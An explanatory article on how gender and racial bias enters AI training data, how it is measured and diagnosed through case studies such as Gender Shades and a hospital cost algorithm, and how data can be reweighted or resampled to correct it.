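# Gender and racial bias from data collection, and whether developers should document their corrections

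## How data bias and its correction are defined

Data bias is a systematic skew in the examples from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns, and it leads the model to treat some groups of people worse than others. The best-studied cases concern women and racial minorities. One common form is underrepresentation, in which a group appears in the data too rarely, or in too few situations, for the model to learn about it well. Another is label bias, in which the recorded answers that the model learns from are skewed against a group. Developers respond with counter-bias corrections, which are deliberate changes to the data, the training or the running system meant to reduce a group bias. To make a correction, developers must decide what the model should produce instead, and people who agree that a model is biased can still disagree about that.

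### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets their values. In the simplest case, the procedure feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the recorded answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next example. A model trained this way on a company's past hiring decisions becomes good at predicting what the company would have decided, but the procedure does not check whether those decisions were fair.

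Deleting the column for sex or race reduces bias less than one might expect, because other columns carry much of the same information. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for something else, as a postcode can for race. The column a model is trained to predict can also be a proxy, as when a hospital uses past health spending to measure medical need.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of general-purpose AI, divides the making of a large model into stages, and people make choices at each one. Developers first collect data, much of it text and images from across the internet, so people who are rarely online are underrepresented. Workers label some of the data, for instance by noting what a picture shows. Developers then filter out duplicates and harmful content. Next, they pretrain the model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples. In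 later training, they use smaller, hand-picked datasets or reward the model for outputs that human raters prefer. Finally, the company builds the model into a product and adds components such as filters that block certain requests and standing instructions that accompany each user's input. Developers can make corrections at any of these stages. Corrections that act on the training data, by collecting, removing, weighting, rewriting or generating examples, are data shaping.

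A model can also exaggerate imbalances in its training data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026), a survey of research on image generators, cites an experiment in which women made up 25% of the training set but about 10% of the images generated for the prompt "engineer". Balanced data therefore do not guarantee balanced output, which is one reason developers also intervene after the dataset is final.

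### Two gaps in one hiring record

Calling a model biased requires measuring its bias, and the two most common measures can give conflicting results. A hypothetical hiring record illustrates both measures. It lists 100 applications to a firm and shows which applicants were qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Hired | 30 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
| Qualified applicants | 30 | 20 |
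| Qualified and hired | 27 | 10 |
| Qualified but missed | 10% | 50% |
| Unqualified but hired | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

The selection-rate gap is the difference between groups in how often they receive the favourable outcome, here 25 percentage points. The error-rate gap is the difference in how often the decision about them is wrong. For the error of rejecting qualified applicants, the gap is 40 points. The opposite error, hiring unqualified applicants, also differed between the groups, with three unqualified men hired and no unqualified women.

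Each measure has advantages. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, the standard catalogue of such definitions, observe that comparing error rates suits the point of view of the people being judged, since it requires that those with the same real outcome be treated the same. It also requires a trustworthy record of that outcome. In a real firm, somebody decided who counted as qualified, and if that person marked women down, the error rates will reflect the mistake. Comparing selection rates doesn't require this record, and Mitchell and colleagues add that it makes sense where almost everyone wants the same decision regardless of the prediction, as with release from jail before trial.

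In the invented record, half of the men and half of the women are qualified, so the firm could close both gaps at once. If it hired 18 of the 20 qualified women and 2 of the 20 unqualified women, it would select 50% of women overall, miss 10% of the qualified ones and hire 10% of the unqualified ones, the same rates as for men.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 40 women are qualified. If the firm makes errors at the same rates for women as for men, it hires 9 of the 10 qualified women and 3 of the 30 unqualified women, or 30% of all the women, compared with 50% of the men. To reach 50%, it must hire eight more women, at most one of whom is qualified. Even if it hires all ten qualified women, it also hires a third of the unqualified women but only a tenth of the unqualified men. If the firm instead lowered the men's rate to 30%, it would hire only 18 men and miss at least 40% of the 30 who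 are qualified.

In general, let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of its qualified members who are hired, and *f* the share of its unqualified members who are hired. The group's selection rate is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the selection-rate gap equals the difference in *p* multiplied by (*t* − *f*). With the changed numbers, the gap is 0.25 × 0.8, or the 20 percentage points found above. It is zero only if the same share of each group is qualified or if qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to be hired (*t* = *f*).

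Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove this result and show what it still allows. In their mortgage example, 33% of established applicants repay on time and 10% of younger ones do. A lender can approve 30% of each group and reject 30% of the good payers in each, but it then approves 10% of the bad payers among the established applicants and about 26% among the younger ones. So the conflict arises when someone wants equal selection rates and equal rates of both kinds of error. Dropping the requirement for one kind of error removes the conflict but puts someone else at a disadvantage.

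Error rates can also conflict with one another. The best-known dispute was over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants rated high risk, roughly the same proportion of each race were rearrested. Mitchell and colleagues explain that both findings were correct, and that no imperfect tool can meet both standards while rearrest rates differ by race. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes that no metric is perfect and that practitioners must choose which trade-off to make.

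### Wrong data, and accurate data about an unjust world

The kind of bias in the changed example depends on why fewer women were qualified. If the assessors used a test that understated women's skills, the example shows statistical bias, in which the data misdescribe the world as it is. If the test was sound but the local college had turned women away for years, it shows social bias (many researchers write "societal"), in which the data correctly describe an unjust world.

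Statistical bias can enter data in several ways. A lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, not for those it refused. Mitchell and colleagues also describe immigrant communities that historically borrowed more through informal channels, so a credit history limited to formal banks understates how reliably their members repay. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) illustrates social bias with redlining, the American practice of denying mortgages to people in Black neighbourhoods. Even a perfectly accurate housing register would show its effects. One dataset can have both kinds of bias. Arrest records are a poor measure of crime where police watch some groups more closely, and even a perfect measure of crime would reflect social conditions and decisions about what to make illegal.

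Statistical bias and social bias call for different remedies. Better data collection can correct statistical bias but not social bias, since more accurate data about an unjust world will show the injustice more accurately. However, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that different biases can have very similar effects on data, so a diagnosis depends partly on prior assumptions. For example, someone who knows only that 10 of 40 women passed the test cannot tell whether it should be replaced.

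Whether a model should reproduce a bias in its data also depends on the model's purpose. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) considers a bank that has made biased loan decisions. A model built to forecast what the bank will do should reproduce the bias, or its forecasts will be wrong. A model built to help decide who gets a loan should instead follow some idea of how the world should be.

In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) reject the premise that data have a true state and that bias is a departure from it. They open with Facebook's "real name" policy, under which an algorithm cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North American users because it classified their names as not real. More Indigenous names in the training data would have reduced those errors, but would not have settled who decides what a real name is or whether the site needs such a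 policy. The objection is strongest for categories that people invent, and weaker for facts such as whether a loan was repaid, where a record can simply be wrong. Still, it shows that calling a bias "statistical" already takes somebody's categories for granted.

### Three things a correction can aim at

A correction target is the state that a correction aims to produce. Image generators make the possible targets easy to see, because the prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify sex or race and the model has to fill them in.

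The most modest correction aims only to restore the balance the data had before filtering. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes removing violent and sexual images from the training data of the company's image generator. The filter cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, probably in part because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often. In a test on an earlier model, the prompt "a ceo" produced more men than women before filtering and almost only men afterwards. OpenAI gave extra weight to the kinds of image the filter had made rarer, which brought both words back to within about 1% of their original frequency. A model successfully corrected to this standard would still draw more male than female chief executives. OpenAI set aside the bias in the original data as a harder problem.

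A second target for correction is the real population. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a change to how the deployed system handles prompts such as "firefighter" that mention no race or gender, so that images would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". After the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. But this measures perceived variety, and a set of images can look varied without matching the makeup of the real population.

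The third is a chosen ideal, most often equal shares regardless of the real figures. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) introduces a tool that lets users choose the target. For the same prompt, one setting divides the images equally among six skin types, about 17% each, while another looks up occupational statistics. In the paper's illustration, the statistics for "doctor" give 55% White, 20% Asian, 6% Black and 19% other.

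No measurement can settle whether a correction should restore the unfiltered data, match the population or aim for an ideal such as equal shares. Restoring the unfiltered data limits the developer's influence but keeps any flaws in how the data were collected. Matching the population suits someone illustrating a report on the workforce, once they have decided whether to match the world, one country or one occupation. However, it repeats any exclusion that produced those figures. Smith and colleagues cite evidence for an ideal from user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. The same finding counts against equal shares, which can leave viewers with false beliefs. Smith and colleagues conclude that equal shares and real-world statistics both rest on a value judgment that researchers largely leave undefended. They also warn that a generator can reach 50/50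 and still serve a group badly.

What counts as "overcorrection" also depends on which target is chosen. The term means going past the target, either by reversing the bias or by falsifying facts about groups. An image generator that draws women as half of all engineers has overcorrected if the target is women's actual share of engineering jobs, but not if the target is equal shares.

### What the finished model leaves hidden

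If a finished image generator shows women in 30% of its pictures of engineers, its developer may have restored the share in the unfiltered collection, matched some country's workforce, or aimed for half and fallen short. An outsider who counts the pictures gets 30% in every case, so the count doesn't reveal which target the developer chose. Nizam and Davis find that earlier methods usually leave the target implicit, which makes it hard to inspect or contest. Their own measure of success sums the squared differences between each group's intended and observed shares, so it can't be calculated without knowing what the developer intended.

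Companies have disclosed varying amounts about the balance they aim for. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reported that men made up 79% of the individuals its new image generator drew, down from 86% with the previous one. OpenAI scored variety on a scale that peaks when groups have equal shares, and promised to raise the score. It also denied that the data pointed to a single "correct" balance, and warned that the output might not match the population of any region. The addendum therefore shows which way OpenAI wants the output to move, but not what final balance it wants. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes filters for personal information and harmful content, but it includes no figures on how the product portrays women or racial groups and names no target. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company had one internally.

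Documentation is a written record of what developers changed and why, regardless of who reads it. The field has standard forms for it, such as the datasheet and the model card. Disclosure means giving part of that record to users, buyers, regulators or the public. The two need separate names because a company can keep excellent records and show them to no one. Miceli and colleagues ask of any "debiased" system, "according to whom and for whom?" The developer can answer the first half by writing down its target, but that doesn't settle whom it should tell.

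## Finding where the data went wrong

A gap in selection rates or error rates shows that a model treats groups differently, but not why. Developers look for signs that distinguish one cause from another, because the remedy depends on the cause. More photographs of dark-skinned women may help a model trained on too few, but more patient records will not help a model that predicts hospital bills when the doctors wanted a forecast of illness.

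### Too few examples

A model learns which features matter by comparing examples, so it has little to compare for a group that rarely appears in its training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the extreme case of a network whose training data included only one Black person. That network would probably treat dark skin as that person's identifying feature, and would never learn to tell Black people apart.

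*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of underrepresentation, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. This task differs from face recognition, which matches a photograph to an identity. Existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing accuracy across groups. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard benchmark for face recognition, an estimated 77.5% of the people were male and 83.5% were white. One system had scored 97.35% on it, but that score was little evidence of how well the system worked for women or people who weren't white.

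Buolamwini and Gebru built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It holds official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. They sorted faces by skin type rather than race, because racial categories change from country to country and cover people who look very different. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical measure of how skin reacts to sun. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is coarse for this purpose, since three of its six types can describe people whom others see as white.

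The table compares the new benchmark with two older ones, IJB-A and Adience, and gives the share of each group that the three programs misclassified.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of IJB-A (2015) | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Share of Adience (2014) | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Share of Pilot Parliaments (2017) | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
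| Microsoft, errors | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++, errors | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM, errors | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, which doesn't show that the errors were concentrated in particular combinations of sex and skin type. Separate figures for sex and for skin type would have shown only part of this pattern.

The European portraits were sharper than most of the African ones, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. The pattern held, and every mistake Microsoft's program made there was on a darker-skinned woman.

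The study is weaker evidence about the cause. IJB-A and Adience are test sets, and none of the three companies disclosed its training data, so the claim that missing faces caused the errors is an inference. A simple shortage of dark faces also doesn't explain the Face++ results, because that program was most accurate on darker men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

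A later re-test supports this inference. By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and on the same benchmark the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker women. The Federation of American Scientists credits Microsoft's improvement to better-balanced data. That is plausible, but the companies did not publish what they changed, and because the portraits were public, a company could have tuned its program to them. IBM reported a lower error rate for darker women on its own copy of the test, about 3.5% against 17% in the re-test, because it counted only the predictions its program made with at least 99% confidence.

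### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition also has gaps. A recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative).

The two errors tend to have different causes. According to *FRTE Demographics*, a results page from NIST, the US standards institute that tests these programs, false negatives depend heavily on image quality. Bad lighting for dark skin raises them, as does a camera fixed too low for tall people. False positives differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because the program gives pairs of strangers from some groups higher scores than pairs from others. Underrepresentation in the training data can cause this. Developers should therefore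 check the camera first if the gap is in false negatives, and the training set if it is in false positives.

The larger gaps are in false positives. NIST sets each program's threshold so that it wrongly matches about one pair of strangers in 33,000 overall, then compares the rate across groups. The Federation of American Scientists calculates from March 2025 results that the ten best programs wrongly matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans on average, women 4.6 times as often as men, and people over 65 about 2.9 times as often as people aged 20 to 35. The top program wrongly matched West African women over 65 about one time in 50, which is 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

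The most extreme ratios may be unreliable. Small groups give noisy estimates, and the ratio of two noisy estimates is even noisier. Photographs from different countries also come from different cameras, and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can count as a false match. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that in practice the company sees differences between racial groups of about 1.5 times. That figure comes from an interested party, but the gap between 1.5 and 23 shows how much the ratio depends on test conditions.

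Group size also complicates database searches, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for European women. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 from Eastern Europe. A group 3.4 times as large would produce roughly 3.4 times as many false alarms, so most of the difference must come from the program. In another of NIST's examples, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

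Whether the gaps are closing depends on whether one measures the difference between error rates or their ratio. If errors fall from 4% to 2% for women and from 2% to 1% for men, the difference has halved but the ratio has not changed. The best programs have become several times more accurate since 2020, so differences have shrunk, while ratios have fallen at some companies and risen at others. Police use remains a problem. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays a Guardian story from November 2026 about an official inspection of British police, which found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The inspectors also found that some officers uploaded blurred pictures and some did not know that a match is a lead rather than evidence.

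### A label that measures the wrong thing

A model can be trained on plenty of examples from every group, predict its label accurately for each, and still be biased if the label is a poor proxy for what its users care about. The standard example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the program's scores and the medical records for patients at a large teaching hospital.

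The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. So the program ranked them as healthier than they were. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the program had ranked equally sick patients equally, the Black share of those automatically enrolled would have risen from 18% to 47%.

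Testing the program against its own label would not have revealed the fault, because it predicted costs about equally well for both races. A sign of the fault appears when people with the same score are compared on a different measure of what the score should represent. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) reports the same sign in other systems. In validation studies of two criminal-justice tools, women were rearrested less often than men with the same risk score, and a large American online lender's pricing model rated women as riskier than their repayments justified.

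Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients using different labels. When the model predicted the number of active chronic illnesses instead of total cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14% to 27%. Working with the manufacturer, they also tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The new labels required no more data about Black patients, but they did require a record of illness separate from the bills, and many organisations don't have one.

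### Records of prejudiced decisions

Sometimes the label accurately records the decisions the developer meant to capture, but the people who made them were prejudiced. The usual example is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which Reuters described in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), citing people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team built models to score applicants from one to five stars, using résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made the models neutral towards those terms but could not be sure that the models would not use other terms in the same way. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and said that its recruiters had never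 used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The public account of the Amazon case doesn't establish that a shortage of women in the data causes bias, though people often cite the case as proof. If the models learned from past hiring decisions, having few women in the data would not by itself make them count the word "women's" against an applicant; résumés with that word must also have fared worse than otherwise similar ones. If the models instead scored how closely a newcomer resembled past applicants, the word's rarity alone could have lowered the score. Amazon never published what the models predicted, so outsiders cannot tell whether label bias or underrepresentation was the cause.

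A developer with access to the model can check for bias in two ways. The first is to look for inputs that affect the model's output even though they reveal a person's group and nothing about ability, such as the name of a women's college. The second is to have new assessors judge a sample of old applications, with names and other signs of sex removed, and see whether the original decisions were harsher on women. The second check costs more but tests the records themselves, while the first can only show what the model learned from them. Researchers now run comparable tests on chatbots by changing the name on a résumé.

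### Stereotypes in ordinary text

Most of the text that language models learn from doesn't record decisions, but the models still pick up stereotypes by learning which words tend to occur together. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an early case, Word2Vec, a system that represents each word based on the words that appear near it. It completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

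Later models rarely give such an answer to a direct question, which makes the association harder to find. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used a method that linguists use on people. Without mentioning race, the researchers gave models short texts in African American English and standard American English, some matched in meaning, and asked what the writer was like or might do for a living.

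Five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, gave speakers of African American English adjectives that were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since the 1930s. When the prompts named Black people outright, the adjectives were much more favourable. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 69% of the dialect speakers and 62% of the others. Training on human feedback had improved the answers about race but not those about dialect.

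Those models are now several generations old, so results for GPT-4 may not hold for a 2026 model. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to newer models and seven regional dialects. All the models tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and this carried over into their decisions. But the bias was stronger when the prompt named the speaker as a dialect speaker than when it only used the dialect. Prejudice against dialects therefore appears in more than one language, but the pattern of polite answers when a group is named and hostile ones when only its dialect is used may be specific to race in America, a subject on which developers have trained their models heavily.

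It is therefore a sign of stereotyped training text when a model responds differently to inputs that have the same content and differ only in a cue to the writer's group. This test shows that the model has learned the association but not which documents it came from, and nobody can read billions of documents to find out. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that bias from the first, large-scale stage of training persists through later tuning, which fits Hofmann's result.

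### Comparing the causes

Most case studies examine one cause at a time and so cannot show which does the most damage. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared three causes by deliberately introducing them into five tables of records about people or places and two collections of medical images. To create underrepresentation, they deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They left the test data unchanged so that they could judge every model trained on the altered data by the same standard.

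Ceccon and colleagues use "proxies" to mean inputs that reveal a person's group, a narrower sense than the one that covers hospital costs. To measure how strong these proxies were, they trained a second model to predict the group from everything else in the record. The score is the probability that this model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

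The table gives the error-rate gap, in percentage points, for people who should receive the favourable outcome. A gap of 8 means the share of these people the model correctly identifies is 8 points lower in the disadvantaged group.

| Task and disadvantaged group | No added fault | Whole group deleted | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
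| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Low-crime communities, non-white | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Skin disease, very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, non-white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Deleting a group had surprisingly little effect on the gap. Even for income, where removing every woman raised the gap to 21 points, removing 80% of them left it at 9. Flipping labels had a much larger effect. The two right-hand extremes are not a fair comparison with deletion, because flipping every favourable label teaches the model something false, while deletion only withholds information. But flipping a fifth of the labels is a modest fault, and in every row it produced a gap at least as large as deleting the whole group did.

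Label bias opened the widest gaps where the inputs were strong proxies for sex or race. A model can treat women's records as worse only if its inputs reveal which records are women's. In the employment data, the inputs mostly didn't reveal race, so the false labels also lowered accuracy for white people and the gap stayed small. A small gap can therefore be a sign that the model is inaccurate for every group. In the income data, removing the inputs that best revealed sex made the model much less sensitive to flipped labels.

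Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasised underrepresentation in training. They also suggest that where labels are somewhat biased, leaving a group out may serve it better than including it. Their evidence for this suggestion is thin. With a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

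The main finding also may not apply to face recognition. In a table of records, a degree or a long work history tends to mean much the same thing for men and women, so a model can learn from men's records and apply what it learns to women. A face recognition program must learn the features themselves, and those that best separate one group's faces may not separate another's. The skin-disease images are some evidence against this explanation, because deleting all the images of very dark skin hardly widened the gap. But deciding whether a lump is a tumour is simpler than telling thousands of people apart, and none of the experiments tested face recognition or a model that generates text or pictures.

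The study also offers measures that a developer can run without a clean test set. For underrepresentation, it subtracts the disadvantaged group's share of the data from the other group's. For proxies, it uses the guessing score just described. For label bias, it averages two differences. In a hiring example, the first is the difference between how often a model ranks a qualified man above an unqualified woman and how often it ranks a qualified woman above an unqualified man. The second is the difference between how well the model separates qualified from unqualified people among men and among women. Biased labels make it harder for the model to sort women by qualification, so the average rises.

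In tests, each measure responded mainly to the fault it was designed to detect, though the label bias measure barely changed on the reoffending data. There are no thresholds for how much bias is too much, and Ceccon and colleagues concede that the measures may not be able to distinguish statistical bias from social bias. Testing a model on held-out data doesn't reveal label bias, because the held-out records have the same biased labels and a model that has learned the prejudice will appear accurate.

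### What this means for collecting more diverse data

Collecting more diverse data, the most common advice about biased models, addresses one of the causes above. It would not have helped the hospital program, because each additional Black patient would have been labelled with a bill that understated their illness, reinforcing the same mistaken pattern. The Gender Equity Policy Institute makes the broader point that some systems need more representative data, while others need a change in what they predict or limits on where they are used.

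Even where missing examples are the problem, including equal numbers from each group may not fix it. The Federation of American Scientists describes BUPT-Balancedface, a collection with equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame. Some experiments with balanced face data still produced unequal accuracy, and a few found that less balanced data gave smaller gaps. But programs from East Asia have done better on East Asian faces, and Western programs on white ones, which is hard to explain without differences in their training data. Severe imbalance clearly does harm, but how much of today's gap comes from milder imbalance is unknown because the companies keep their training sets private.

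Image generators can exaggerate the imbalances in their data. Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that makes a generator depict women in each occupation as often as they appear in official labour statistics. A developer who finds that women are missing from the data, perhaps because a safety filter removed them, may still not know how many to put back.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled examples from a minority group for testing first, and only then for training. That seems right for decisions based on records, where a few hundred trustworthy labels can reveal a fault that a million biased ones would hide. For faces and voices, the case for diverse training data remains strong. In either setting, checking the label first takes little work compared with a large collection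 effort that might make matters worse.

### When outputs become training data

Models now produce much of the text and many of the pictures that later models learn from, so bias in one model could reinforce bias in the next. The Gender Equity Policy Institute lists this feedback loop as one of four ways AI fails women, but its summary includes no measurement of it.

The image generator described earlier was trained on data with 25% women, but women made up only about 10% of the engineers it drew. If the next model learned only from that output and shrank the share in the same proportion, it would draw 4% women, and the one after that 1.6%. If half of each new training set were instead fresh pictures with 25% women, the share would fall to 7%, then 6.4%, and settle at 6.25%. The bias would still be worse than in the first model, but it would stop growing. Whether the bias keeps growing or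 levels off depends on how much fresh material is added and how strongly each model exaggerates the bias.

Laboratory studies support this account. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs and found that minority groups could lose both accuracy and representation, even when the original data were unbiased. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) found that bias amplification stays limited when a model's outputs resemble random draws from its training data, and grows when the model tends to give the most likely answer. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that errors stay bounded when developers add generated data to the original data instead of replacing them, though they measured overall quality, not differences between groups.

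There is therefore good evidence that feedback can amplify bias, but only weak evidence that it has done so in commercial models. Developers select and filter the output they train on, and some generate examples to fill gaps, which could reduce bias instead. Biderman and colleagues list as an open question whether generated data compound a bias or only make it harder to detect. To find out for its own model, a developer would compare how groups appear in the human-made and machine-made parts of the training set, and track both from one version to the next. This is feasible for examples the developer generated itself, but text and pictures from the web seldom carry a reliable label of who or what made them.

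## Correcting the training data

Data shaping changes the data a model learns from, but not the training procedure. Each method moves the data towards a target. Even when nobody has stated the target, it is often built into a formula or a default setting.

### Collecting the missing examples

Targeted collection is the obvious remedy for underrepresentation. The developer counts the examples it has for each combination of characteristics, such as dark-skinned women over 65. It then estimates how far additional examples would reduce the model's errors for each combination, and spends its budget where the expected reduction is largest. After collecting the data, it retrains the model and measures the errors again. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that automate parts of this work, including Slice Tuner, which divides a collection budget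 among groups to improve both accuracy and fairness.

More examples help only if a shortage of examples is causing the errors. A method from 2018 checks this by splitting each group's errors into variance, noise and bias. Variance comes from having too few examples and shrinks as the developer adds more. Noise remains when the inputs lack necessary information. If a lender's credit files omit informal loans, for example, the lender needs to add a column for them, because more files with the same columns won't help. Bias, in this technical sense, means that the model is too simple to capture the group's pattern, so the developer needs a different model.

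Developers can check whether more data would help a group by training on half of its examples, then on all of them, and seeing whether errors are still falling. Deck and colleagues observe that case studies usually train on everything available, so they cannot show whether more data would have helped. Of the 41 studies in their review that change data to improve fairness, six deal with acquiring new data, 35 modify existing data, and none does both. Deck and colleagues suspect that developers avoid collecting data because it is expensive and the benefit is hard to predict. Collection can also wrong the people it is meant to help, for instance if a company gathers their sensitive data without consent.

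### Reweighing the hiring record

Reweighing requires no new data. The developer gives each example a weight, and the training procedure multiplies the model's error on that example by the weight before adjusting the model. An example with a weight of 2 counts as if it appeared twice. The standard formula comes from *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011), and IBM's fairness toolkit AIF360 includes it.

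The formula compares the data with an imaginary version in which group and outcome are unrelated. The weight of an example is

P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome).

In the hiring record, 60% of applicants are men and the firm hired 40% of all applicants. If sex made no difference, hired men would make up 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of the record. They actually make up 30%, so each hired man gets a weight of 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. The same calculation gives the other weights.

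| | Records | Expected if sex made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Rejected men | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Hired women | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |

After weighting, the 30 hired men count as 24 of 60 and the 10 hired women as 16 of 40, so the men's hiring rate falls from 50% to 40% and the women's rises from 25% to 40%. Kamiran and Calders kept the overall rate fixed because they had in mind decisions with a limited supply, such as loans or university places. They also wanted the finished model to work without sex as an input. The developer needs the sex column to calculate the weights, but can leave it out when using the model to assess new applicants.

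Reweighting balances selection rates in the training data, but the model may reproduce that balance only roughly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* adds that correcting data this way does not ensure that error-rate gaps close. In the hiring record, for example, the firm had rejected 10% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women. After weighting, the figures are about 14% and 33%. The gap falls from 40 percentage points to about 19, partly because the rate for qualified men gets worse. The formula uses only sex and the hiring decision, so it gives a qualified woman whom the firm wrongly rejected the same reduced weight as an unqualified woman it rejected.

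### Resampling and relabelling

Some training programs cannot handle weights. For these, the developer can resample, copying and deleting records to get the same totals that weights would give. In the hiring record, the developer would delete six hired men and six rejected women, and copy six rejected men and six hired women. The simplest method is to choose these records at random. Kamiran and Calders also tested a version in which the developer trains a preliminary model to score every applicant, then picks the records closest to the line between hiring and rejection, on the theory that prejudice matters most in borderline cases.

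Resampling either discards real examples from larger groups or copies examples from smaller ones, which adds no new information. If a group has only a handful of members, the model may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. When OpenAI looked for training images that predecessors of its DALL·E 2 image generator had reproduced, every image it found had near-duplicates in the dataset. Copying the few photographs of a rare group many times could therefore lead a generator to reproduce those people's pictures.

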